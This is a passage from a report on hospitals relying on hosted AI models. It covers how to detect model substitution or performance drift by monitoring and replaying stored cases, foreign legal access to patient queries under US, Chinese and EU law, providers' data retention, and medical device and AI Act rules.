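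A different test helps a hospital check whether a foreign host is running the open-weight model the hospital pays for on every request. A dishonest host could answer one request in ten with a cheaper substitute. Honest hosts' answers also vary, because hosts choose different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this variation by first adjusting for any shift that affects the whole batch of answers, then counting the individual answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to write.

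With 200 requests, this method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. In one set-up, it never detected that the host was using the previous release of the same model. It also needs a copy of the weights, so it cannot check GPT or Claude. Passing such a test does not certify a service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, cautions that a test of this type covers only the samples tested.

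The last step is a gate, a rule that no update goes live until it has passed the written requirements. A gate works well for a new snapshot, because the old one keeps running while the hospital tests. It cannot hold back a retrained filter or a faulty server, because these affect patients before anyone has tested them. If a test then fails, the hospital can only switch the score off or move to another model. Chishti and colleagues admit they chose their pass marks by intuition. Strict pass marks cause false alarms, and lax ones let real faults through.

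### How long it takes one hospital to notice

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's sepsis tool had a sensitivity of 92% when it went live, which means that it caught 92 of every 100 septic patients. A change then lowers this to 87%. The hospital wants at least an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of septic patients it needs is

[(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.87 × 0.13)) / (0.92 − 0.87)]² ≈ 213

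The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Among 213 septic patients, the hospital should expect the tool to miss about 17 if nothing has changed and about 28 if it has got worse, so it would raise the alarm at 24 or more misses.

If 5% of emergency patients have sepsis, the hospital must see 4,260 patients to reach 213 cases, which takes 28 days at 150 patients a day. By then the tool has missed about 11 septic patients whom it would previously have caught. At the 2% rate used in the retirement calendar, the wait is 71 days, but the number of extra missed patients is the same because the hospital still needs 213 cases.

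This calculation is optimistic because it treats the original 92% as exactly known. If the hospital had estimated that figure from a sample of similar size, it would need about 464 cases from before the change and 464 from after it. The calculation also leaves out the work of establishing who had sepsis, including among patients with low scores, which can take days for each case.

| What the hospital watches | What it needs | Time at 150 patients a day |
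|---|---|---|
| Fall from 92% to 87%, 5% of patients septic | 213 septic patients | 28 days |
| The same fall, 2% of patients septic | 213 septic patients | 71 days |
| The same fall, original figure also an estimate, 5% septic | 464 septic patients after the change | 62 days |
| Fall from 92% to 72%, 5% septic | About 23 septic patients | 3 days |
| Share of all patients who get an alert, same fall to 87% | About 88,000 patients | 19 months |
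| Stored cases | 213 past septic patients | About 11 minutes |

The row about alerts covers monitoring that looks only at the model's outputs, which Guan and colleagues distinguish from monitoring that uses confirmed diagnoses. Monitoring outputs is quicker because it doesn't require waiting for a diagnosis. But if 10% of all patients normally get an alert, a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 87% lowers that share only to 9.75%. Counting alerts would therefore reveal a broken tool within days but would be useless for detecting a slight decline in performance.

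Testing with stored cases is fast because the hospital doesn't have to wait for septic patients to arrive. Sending 213 old cases one after another takes about 11 minutes at three seconds each. At Penda's four cents per patient, each run would cost about $8.50, or $3,100 a year if the hospital did it every night.

A replay is also more sensitive, because it compares the model's old and new answers about the same patients. If the model now misses five patients it used to catch, and catches none it used to miss, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is (1/2)⁵, about 3%. Five patients out of 213 is a fall of just over two percentage points. The hospital would first have to repeat the replay a few times, since some answers change between runs even when the model has not changed. It should also store cases without sepsis, so that it can notice if the model starts to raise the alarm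 about everybody.

### What stored cases miss

Replaying old cases keeps the patients constant, so it can only detect changes in the system that answers. Guan and colleagues list changes in the patients and the disease. The patient population can shift, for instance when a nearby hospital closes and its elderly patients start arriving. A disease can become more common during an outbreak, so that a given score now means a higher risk. New guidelines can redefine the disease, which makes some of the stored outcomes wrong. Any of these changes can make a model less accurate even if the model itself stays the same.

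A replay at 3 am would also have missed a fault that lasted an hour at midday, such as the peak of Anthropic's routing error. A fault in 1% of requests throughout the day would affect about two of the 213 stored cases. Spreading the cases over 24 hours, about nine an hour, improves the odds of catching a short fault at no extra cost.

Testing with stored notes may also bypass part of the real system. If a technician sends the notes straight to the API, the test will not detect an error in the record system or in the integrator's prompt. Notes from two years ago lack new drugs, new form layouts and any mention of a disease that a filter has since started to block.

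Monitoring live patients is slow but covers all of these. The hospital needs both replays and live monitoring. Twenty-eight days is a fair estimate of how long a moderate fault that replays miss could go unnoticed.

### Whether providers allow the tests

Providers' terms of service may discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict it in some way. Cohere, one of the two most open companies on their scorecard, expressly forbids using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI more broadly forbid using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

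A hospital that replays its own cases to check its own tool is not competing with anyone, and Abraham and Bucknall cite no case of a provider acting against a hospital for doing this. The risk of such action is probably greater for an integrator that also trains models, or for a hospital that publishes a comparison of several providers. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing in the public interest. Until regulators do, a hospital that gets its model through an integrator may not know which provider's terms apply to its tests, because the integrator accepted them.

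## Foreign legal access to patient queries

A hospital that checks its model every night by replaying 213 stored sepsis cases sends those patients' notes to its provider each time. If the provider keeps queries for 30 days, it holds 6,390 copies at any time, in addition to the notes from the live tool. Courts and government agencies in the provider's country can order the company to hand over any records it holds, and the hospital may never find out.

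### What a query contains and who keeps a copy

Penda's record system removes the patient's name before it sends anything to OpenAI, but it still sends the complaint, test results, diagnosis and medicines. These details can be enough to identify someone. For example, a clinic may have seen only one 34-year-old with cystic fibrosis on a given morning. Anyone who can match the time of the query with the integrator's records can also get the name. An AI scribe may send much more, because it works from whatever the patient said aloud, which might include drug use or an expired visa.

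Clinicians also send notes on their own initiative. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that Monument Health, an American hospital group, blocked the AI search tool OpenEvidence after finding that one physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. No foreign authority was involved. But OpenEvidence received 271 million queries from 952,008 American clinicians in two and a half years, so even a small share with patient details would cover many patients.

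The integrator usually logs each query and its answer. The first Penda study could count red responses that no clinician ever saw, so somebody must have stored them. Providers keep their own logs to look for abuse, and some features of an API create further copies. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists them for Claude in unusual detail:

| Copy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Prompt cache (numbers computed from a prompt, which speed up the next query) | In memory only, until the cache expires |
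| Template that fixes the format of the answer | Up to 24 hours after its last use |
| Queries submitted in bulk for later processing | 29 days |
| Data in the tool that runs code for the model | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Queries to Fable 5 and its successors | 30 days by default |
| Queries that a safety system flags | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic warns health customers to keep patient information out of the templates, because they lack the protections that prompts get. A careless integrator could still put a patient's name in one. Backups can outlast the original files, so a hospital also needs to ask when the backups are deleted.

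### What encryption can hide

Some services cannot hand over what their users write. When an American grand jury demanded an account's records from the messaging app Signal this October, it could provide only the account's creation date and last connection, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the community news site anoni.net. Signal's servers relay encrypted messages that only users' devices can decrypt. A language model cannot work this way because it computes its answer from the unencrypted text.

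Ordinary encryption protects patient notes on the way to the data centre and while stored there. The machine has to decrypt them before inference, and whoever controls the machine can copy them during those few seconds. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large models.

A hospital can hold its own encryption keys for stored data, as some of Microsoft's customers do. The host then needs the hospital's key server to open a file, and the hospital can refuse. If prosecutors demand logs encrypted this way, the host can give them only files they cannot read. The keys do not protect a query while the model is answering it, or logs that the provider encrypts with its own keys.

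Confidential computing protects the notes during inference as well. The processor encrypts the memory of a running program with a key that stays inside the chip, so the host's staff see only scrambled data. The hospital's software first requests a signed fingerprint of the program from the chip, and sends the notes only if the fingerprint matches an inspected version.

Confidential computing protects patient queries only as well as the program that processes them. If that program writes queries to a log, the log is as exposed as any other. The hospital also has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections switched on. They needed physical access to the server, which a cloud host has.

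### American prosecutors and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that the warrant did not reach data held abroad. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. In *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty*, Strain (2026), who chairs the British Medical Association's board of science, warns British hospitals that storing their data in Britain does not put it beyond this law.

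Strain is right about the location of the servers, but he does not mention that prosecutors need a warrant to get the text of a prompt. A judge grants one if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For account details such as names and login times, prosecutors often need only a subpoena. Investigators do not have to tell the customer about a warrant for content, and they can ask the judge to forbid the provider from telling anyone.

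They can also ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, as Anthropic notes in its report on government requests. The provider may therefore still hold a note about three months after it would otherwise have deleted it.

Clinical notes are rarely evidence of a crime, but they could be if, for example, a drug company falsified a trial at a German hospital to win FDA approval. American prosecutors would want the trial patients' notes. Traditionally, they would ask the German authorities for them, and a German court could apply German rules on medical secrecy. Prosecutors can bypass that court with a warrant addressed to the hospital's American provider.

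The CLOUD Act gives providers a special right to contest a warrant that would make them break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed one. The EU and Kenya still had no agreement in 2025, although the EU began negotiating in 2019. Without an agreement, providers can still ask a judge to take foreign law into account, but this may not change the outcome.

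Choosing a European provider does not always avoid the Act, because American courts may have jurisdiction over a French AI company with an office and customers in the United States.

### Intelligence agencies and section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies order providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court approves the programme's procedures each year. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists the programme's subjects as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. The orders are secret, so a hospital would not be notified.

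FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under existing orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), these orders remain in force until they expire, providers can challenge them but must otherwise obey, and the court can punish a provider that refuses. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027.

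If Congress does not renew the law, the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would better protect foreign patients. But it may not happen, since Sledge reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law this year. Intelligence officials asked Congress in November to restore it, and as of 18 November Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill.

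Much of the argument in Congress is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that a warrant requirement would not protect users abroad.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center, told Congress that a 2024 amendment lets the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. The government could very probably demand help from AI providers even before the amendment.

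Intelligence agencies collect the communications of chosen targets, whom they select by details such as an email address or phone number. A query from a clinic travels under the integrator's account and may contain no name, so an agency would have to target the integrator or the hospital to get it. This is far-fetched for most hospitals, but less so for one in a capital city that treats ministers and generals, because agencies have long taken an interest in the health of foreign leaders.

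### Lawsuits between other people

In an American civil suit, either side can demand relevant documents from the other and send subpoenas to third parties. Nobody needs to suspect a crime, and the people whose data is sought may have no connection to the case.

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train models. The newspaper suspected that deleted chats contained evidence, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all its output logs, including those it would normally have deleted. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

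OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains who was covered:

| Customer | Did OpenAI have to keep the data? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without a zero data retention agreement | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI stored nothing to keep |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

A small practice on the Team plan was therefore covered, but a large hospital on the Enterprise plan was not. For hospitals whose software used the API, coverage depended on the integrator's contract.

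OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. It continued to store some data created between April and September because the newspaper still wanted it, but it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain.

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled its patients between April and July 2025, within this period. If the account behind AI Consult had no zero data retention agreement, OpenAI had to keep those patients' notes, without their names, for a copyright case in New York. The exception for Europeans would not have covered them. It is unclear whether any of the notes are still in the store.

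OpenAI fought the order, locked the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and said in October 2025 that it was not handing that data over. In January 2026, however, Stein upheld an order that OpenAI give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million other ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The sample came from consumer accounts, so it did not include queries from hospital software on the API, but it might have included those of a doctor who had used a personal account.

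Private litigants have a harder time getting a particular customer's data. American courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, as barring providers from giving them the content of customers' messages on a subpoena alone. How far this protects prompts to a model is still uncertain. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing data in response to civil requests, where notice is legally possible and appropriate. If the hospital bought its tool from an integrator, the "user" notified is probably the integrator.

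### Services hosted in China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police and state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. These agencies need approval under "strict" procedures, but not necessarily from an independent court. Companies do not have to notify the person concerned where the law requires secrecy.

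DeepSeek's own chatbot and API store user data in China. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful, saying DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was protected in China to a level equivalent to the EU's. The Chinese state's powers are broader than American authorities', and outsiders know much less about how it uses them because nobody publishes figures comparable to ODNI's.

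A hospital can avoid the risk of Chinese legal access to patient queries by running one of DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own premises or through a European host, since no query then goes to China.

### What European law can stop

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts sending personal data outside Europe. A German hospital can send patient notes to another country if the European Commission has found that country's protection adequate. Otherwise, the hospital usually needs a contract with standard clauses, and it must check whether the foreign country's laws would make those clauses ineffective. The clauses require the recipient to tell the hospital about government demands for the data where the law allows it.

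The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down the Commission's arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. In the second ruling, in 2020, it objected in particular to section 702, because the law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court.

The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers American companies that join it. It relies on Executive Order 14086, in which President Biden limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a court to review complaints from abroad. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes these restrictions as self-imposed, so a president could remove them.

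Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He lost in September 2025 and appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court had judged the framework as it stood in 2023, and an appeal can raise only points of law, so later events will not help his appeal. In January 2025, for instance, President Trump dismissed three members of the board that monitors American surveillance for privacy violations, leaving it without a quorum. Such changes matter more to the Commission, which must amend, suspend or repeal the framework if American protection is no longer adequate. If the framework no longer applied, hospitals would have to go back to the standard clauses, as many did after 2020.

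These rules give less protection to a hospital that uses an American company's model in Frankfurt, because the company could still disclose notes held in Germany to foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, though the GDPR may allow the transfer on other grounds. A company that breaks the transfer rules risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

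In a 1987 case about French companies, the US Supreme Court decided that a foreign law against handing over evidence does not take away an American court's power to order its disclosure. The judge weighs the foreign country's interests and may still order disclosure. The provider then has to choose which law to break, and it will probably obey the court that can punish its head office immediately.

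A country's professional secrecy rules may not protect patient queries held by a foreign provider. German doctors who reveal a patient's secrets can go to prison for up to a year. Since 2017 they have been able to use outside service providers if they bind them to secrecy. German law also limits what prosecutors can seize from doctors and their service providers. American federal courts protect conversations with psychotherapists but recognise no general doctor-patient privilege. American prosecutors could therefore obtain notes from an American provider that German prosecutors could not seize from the hospital.

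In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without the French authorities' agreement. Under oath, he said he could not, but added that it had never happened. He also said that Microsoft examines every request and resists those without a legal basis. At the time, Microsoft's cloud held France's national platform for health research data.

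Any honest lawyer for an American company would have given the same answer as Carniaux, though his is sometimes quoted as a confession. His claim that such access had never happened is more informative, but it comes from the company itself and can cover only the requests he was allowed to know about.

Hospitals outside Europe rely on their own countries' laws. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires the patient's consent before anyone processes sensitive data abroad, but it would not bind an American court either.

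### How long the provider keeps the notes

A provider cannot hand over past queries that it no longer has, so how long it keeps them matters as much as the laws it is subject to. Hospitals cannot change those laws, but they can sometimes negotiate the retention period.

If a provider keeps every query for the same period, the number it holds is the number it receives each day multiplied by the number of days. For the hypothetical hospital, with one query for each of its 150 daily patients:

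| Arrangement | Queries the provider holds |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention, nothing flagged | Only the one it is answering |
| Zero data retention, 1% flagged and kept for two years | About 1,100 |
| 30-day retention | 4,500 |
| No zero data retention during the 2025 OpenAI order, by its last day | About 24,900 |

The last figure assumes that OpenAI still had the previous 30 days of queries when the order began on 13 May and then kept those from the next 136 days. The second figure only illustrates that some queries are kept even under zero retention. It is not an estimate, because Anthropic does not publish how often it flags health queries.

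Anthropic's newest models are a clear example of how these terms can change. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all queries to the model for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention agreements. The rule still applies by default, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends it to Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and the restricted Mythos models. It also applies when customers use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Older Claude models stay under each customer's existing terms.

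Anthropic keeps requests because some misuse shows up only across many of them. An attacker can split a cyberattack into harmless-looking pieces, spread them over several accounts, or use a stolen login from a respectable firm. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a system that checks each request and then discards it would miss this. Hospitals benefit from some of this monitoring, since their logins can be stolen too. But a hospital that wants help with triage has to leave 4,500 patients' notes with a foreign company so that it can catch hackers, and the benefit to those patients doesn't justify the risk.

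In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it expected its data log requirement to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". To compete, OpenAI previewed a safety system for businesses that does not require it to keep their data. Anthropic then offered a compromise, planned to be phased in from autumn 2026, in which customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own keys while Anthropic's software checks them for misuse.

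Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic limits this to customers' own internal business applications and can withdraw it. Some companies that build products on Claude may offer the same terms to their customers, if Anthropic agrees. A hospital that reaches Fable 5.2 through an integrator therefore cannot assume it has zero retention, even if the integrator does.

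Running inference in the customer's own cloud account would change who receives the legal demand. If the account is with Amazon, prosecutors can still seek the logs from Amazon, and the logs would stay unreadable only if encrypted with keys that Amazon cannot use.

American hospitals can also sign a contract under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes how this contract lets them send patient data to these models with encryption, access controls, and 30-day storage. A foreign hospital might be able to sign it too, but the contract would not protect its data from a warrant, because HIPAA allows disclosure under a court order.

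An integrator with a zero retention agreement can also have patient data stored by mistake. Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation, so it does not carry over to a second account opened for a new region. The API does not block features that store data. If an integrator starts sending discharge summaries in bulk overnight to save money, Anthropic will store them for 29 days and the API will not return an error.

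Anthropic's default retention period is unclear. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not keep the content of conversations by default, except for the newest models. But Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* calls 30-day retention the "standard" setting. A hospital without a zero retention agreement should assume that its conversations are kept for 30 days.

### How often authorities ask

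There seems to be no public case of a foreign authority obtaining a hospital's prompts from an AI provider. This is somewhat reassuring, but a secret order would not become public, and hospitals have been sending prompts for only a few years.

Providers publish figures on government requests. OpenAI received 13 demands for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data in 10 cases. In the second half of 2025 it received 75 and disclosed data in 62, affecting 84 accounts. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content demands, 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests.

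Anthropic reported far fewer government requests. It received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two for content, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data.

The companies argue that such requests are rare and that they examine each one. Anthropic requires valid legal process, may reject vague or overly broad requests, and normally notifies the user. It also wants agencies to go to the customer first, so a prosecutor seeking a hospital's notes would have to ask the hospital. OpenAI (2025) has similar rules, with an exception for life-threatening emergencies.

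Requests for user data are rare relative to OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users, with 146 in six months, and most hospitals will probably never be the subject of one. But the number of requests rose elevenfold in eighteen months. The argument that companies contest requests has less support, since OpenAI disclosed data in 83% of requests for content in late 2025, though many of these were presumably proper warrants that it had no reason to fight.

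One account can also contain queries about many patients. If an integrator serves 40 hospitals through a single OpenAI account, a demand for that account's content counts as one request and one account in the statistics.

These totals exclude national security requests, which the American government lets companies report only in broad ranges. Anthropic publishes these figures once a year with a one-year delay, so its figures for 2026 are unlikely to appear before 2028.

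## What health regulators require

Health regulators have little direct power over companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most health regulations apply to the integrator that sells a clinical tool and the hospital that uses it, and both are responsible for a model that neither can inspect or guarantee will keep running. Regulators expect them to control changes to the tool, monitor it in use, keep it available, and keep patient data under an approved jurisdiction.

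### Who counts as the manufacturer

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medical device is the company that sells it under its own name, and software is a device if that company intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. An integrator that sells a sepsis score is therefore a manufacturer and must itself comply with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The model provider usually is not a manufacturer. OpenAI, for example, sells its API for general use and does not present it as a diagnostic tool, so device law does not cover the company even when its model produces the whole score. British and American law lead to much the same result.

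This could change. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health care services in January 2026, and the more they say these can do in diagnosis, the harder it will be to argue that they only sell a general tool.

A hospital can also be the manufacturer. If it builds a triage tool from an API and a prompt, EU law lets it use the tool in-house without the usual certificate, provided that it has a quality system, can show that no equivalent product on the market meets its needs, and does not pass the tool to another organisation. When a doctor types symptoms into a chatbot on a phone, as some Israeli doctors may now be doing, device rules do not apply because there is no medical device or manufacturer.

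American law also exempts some decision support software if the clinician can independently review the reasons for its advice. A tool like AI Consult might qualify, but a sepsis score that ranks patients in the queue before anyone has examined them would be less likely to qualify.

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends more scrutiny of the model itself. Its January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in images and sound as well as text, contains more than 40 recommendations. One is that governments should assign an agency to assess and approve these models, and the applications built on them, for use in health care. Another is that independent auditors should examine widely used models after release. Governments are not required to follow the guidance.

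The EU's AI Act gives most duties for a high-risk system to the integrator, which it calls the "provider", but the model's supplier has duties too. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to give integrators technical documentation. The amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also require the integrator and its model supplier to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the weights.

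A separate article covers companies that turn another company's general AI system into a high-risk one. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The requirement for a written agreement has no such exception. But a small integrator still has little power to negotiate the terms, and the article does not list advance notice of changes among the things the agreement must cover.

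### Controlling changes

In the United States, the FDA requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since software changes often, Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again.

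The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan include a description of the specific changes; a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, with pass marks set in advance; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The 2025 edition keeps the same three parts. For a sepsis tool, the plan might allow the integrator to replace one model snapshot with its successor if the new one detects at least 90% of the cases in a stored set of septic patients and performs no worse than the old one in children.

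The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, however, a device that departs from it generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, so the manufacturer may not sell it and the agency can seize it.

The FDA wrote the guidance for devices that "the manufacturer intends to modify over time", which suits a company that trains its own model. An integrator using someone else's API can plan for model retirements because they come with a date, although it may be hard to describe a successor that does not exist yet as a "specific" change. The integrator cannot plan for a retrained filter or a routing fault that it learns about weeks later. The FDA also counts it as a deviation when a manufacturer *cannot* follow its plan. Under a strict reading, an unannounced update by the provider could therefore put the integrator in breach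 of a plan it was trying to follow. The FDA does not appear to have applied this reading to anyone, and punishing the integrator would be harsh, but the risk is a good reason for integrators to monitor the model.

In the EU, a manufacturer must report substantial changes to its notified body, a usually private organisation that a government has authorised to check devices. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer needs the body's approval before making the change. Software that informs treatment decisions is classed by how much harm a wrong decision could do, so a sepsis score would probably fall into one of the top two classes. EU guidance from 2020 treats a changed algorithm as a significant change. That guidance applies to older devices that still rely on certificates from before the 2017 regulation, but replacing the language model in a newer device would presumably count as significant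 too.

The need for outside approval makes a model's retirement much harder to manage. The hypothetical hospital's four-month replacement schedule did not include this approval. If a notified body took three months to review the new model, the replacement would take seven months, longer than the notice any major provider normally gives.

Both systems also rely on a quality standard, ISO 13485, which the FDA adopted into its own rules from 2 February 2026. It requires manufacturers to evaluate their suppliers and, "where applicable", to have a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before changing what it sells in a way that affects the agreed requirements. This is the nearest thing in device law to a rule against unannounced updates. But the duty falls on the manufacturer, which has to persuade the supplier to sign, and "where applicable" is open to interpretation. In their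 published terms, providers promise notice of model retirements but generally promise nothing about filters, routing or the software that runs the model.

England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, which apply even to software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 binds the company that makes the system, and DCB0160 binds the NHS organisation that deploys it. Both organisations must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and what they have done about them, write a safety case, and repeat the process when the system changes.

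DCB0160 is unusually useful here because it requires the hospital to assess hazards itself, regardless of who owns the model. A safety officer can enter "the model stops answering" or "the model changes without notice" in the log on the first day. Its weakness is that a hospital repeats the assessment only when it knows that something has changed, and the provider itself took weeks to discover the Claude faults of 2025.

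According to NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a scribe that writes summaries with generative AI is likely to count as a medical device, while one that only transcribes speech may not. Under the guidance, suppliers should meet the DCB0129 standard, hospitals should meet DCB0160, and the product should be registered with the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator. Suppliers can register a device in the lowest class on their own declaration, without anyone outside the company examining the underlying model.

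The MHRA has long planned to move more software into classes that need an independent check, and in 2023 it published joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada on change control plans. The government has now published draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations, which the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) calls the most significant overhaul of Great Britain's pre-market rules in years. Until Parliament passes them, the older, looser classes apply.

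### When the AI Act's duties begin

Under the AI Act, a change does not count as a "substantial modification" if the integrator described it in advance and the first assessment covered it. This rule is close to the American plan, and it also does not cover changes that the integrator did not foresee.

None of the Act's high-risk duties apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, they start on two dates:

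| System | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A sepsis triage tool could fall into both rows, in which case the integrator should presumably work to the earlier date. A simple scribe may fall into neither, because a device is high-risk under the second row only if it needs an outside check, and a scribe in the lowest class does not.

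The EU delayed these dates by a year or more, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, says the extra year does not make up for the time legislators have lost. It expects governments may be able to start authorising assessors under the Act in early 2027, which leaves about a year and a half.

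Tools already on the market before these dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The July amendments clarified the scope of this exemption, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For a tool on a hosted model, the exemption will probably be short. An integrator that launches a sepsis triage score in November 2027 would not need to comply that December, but when its provider retires the model a year or so later, the integrator will have to replace the core of the product and will likely lose the exemption. The provider would in effect determine when the high-risk rules start to apply. An integrator with an open-weight model could keep the exemption for as long as it kept the model unchanged.

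### Monitoring the tool in use

Device makers must monitor their products after sale. In the EU, a manufacturer must collect data on how its device performs and report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died. It must also report a statistically significant rise in lesser incidents. Great Britain has had similar rules since June 2025. American manufacturers usually have 30 days to report an incident, and American hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused.

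In the EU, a fall in accuracy can count as an incident even if no one has been hurt, but the reporting deadline runs only from when the manufacturer learns of it. The hypothetical hospital would need about 28 days to notice that its sepsis score's sensitivity had fallen from 92% to 87%. If it told the integrator that day and the integrator took the full 15 days allowed for reporting, the regulator would learn of the problem about six weeks after it began.

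An integrator could finish the test much faster if its customers shared their results. Suppose 40 hospitals of the same size use the tool. Together they see 6,000 emergency patients a day, so the 213 septic patients needed for the test would arrive in about 17 hours. Confirming the diagnoses would take longer, but even a week would be much faster than a month. This is a good reason to give the integrator the main monitoring duty, and an even better reason to give some of it to the provider, which sees every integrator's traffic. No device regulator requires providers to monitor clinical performance.

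Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a hospital will also have to monitor the system according to the integrator's instructions, and suspend it and tell the integrator if it appears to be dangerous. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A zero data retention agreement complicates this slightly, because the provider deletes the query while the hospital or the integrator has to keep a record that it was made.

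### Keeping the service available

Most rules on availability apply to the hospital. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers health care providers with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must have backups, disaster recovery and a plan for operating during a crisis, and must manage security risks from their suppliers. A large hospital that fails to do this can be fined €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, though national laws can be more lenient with public bodies. HIPAA similarly requires American hospitals to prepare for losing their electronic systems.

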